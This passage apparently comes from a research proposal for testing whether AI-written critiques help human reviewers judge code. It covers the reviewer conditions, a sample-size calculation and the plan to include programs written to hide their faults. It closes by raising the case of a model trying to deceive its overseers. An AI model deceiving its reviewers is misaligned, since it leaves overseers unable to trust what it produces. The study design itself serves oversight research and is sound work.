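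A frozen solver would revise each program eight times after each critique and eight times without one, for 8,000 revisions in total. Human reviewers would see each program with one critique or none, without knowing which critic wrote it. They would have a limited time to decide whether to accept the program, rate how serious any fault is and point to their evidence. No reviewer would see the same program twice.

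Reviewers without a critique should have the tools they would normally use. In one comparison in *Confirmation bias* (2025), two groups could research GPT-4's answers online, and only one also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to check them. As in tests with solvers, another group should see only the critic's verdict.

With three reviewers for each program in each of the six conditions, the study needs 3,600 reviews, or 600 hours at ten minutes each. If reviewers are right about 70% of the time, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of at least 2.6 percentage points. The study could therefore detect an effect of about eight points but would probably miss a three-point effect.

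The most informative result would be how closely solver gains track reviewer gains across critiques of the same program. Averages over different programs could mislead, because an obvious bug is easy for both the solver and the reviewer, which would make their gains look more closely linked than they are. The researchers should also include programs written to hide their faults. If the outcome-trained critic helps reviewers with ordinary mistakes but not hidden ones, it would be useful for everyday code review but unsafe to rely on for overseeing a model that might be trying to deceive its reviewers.
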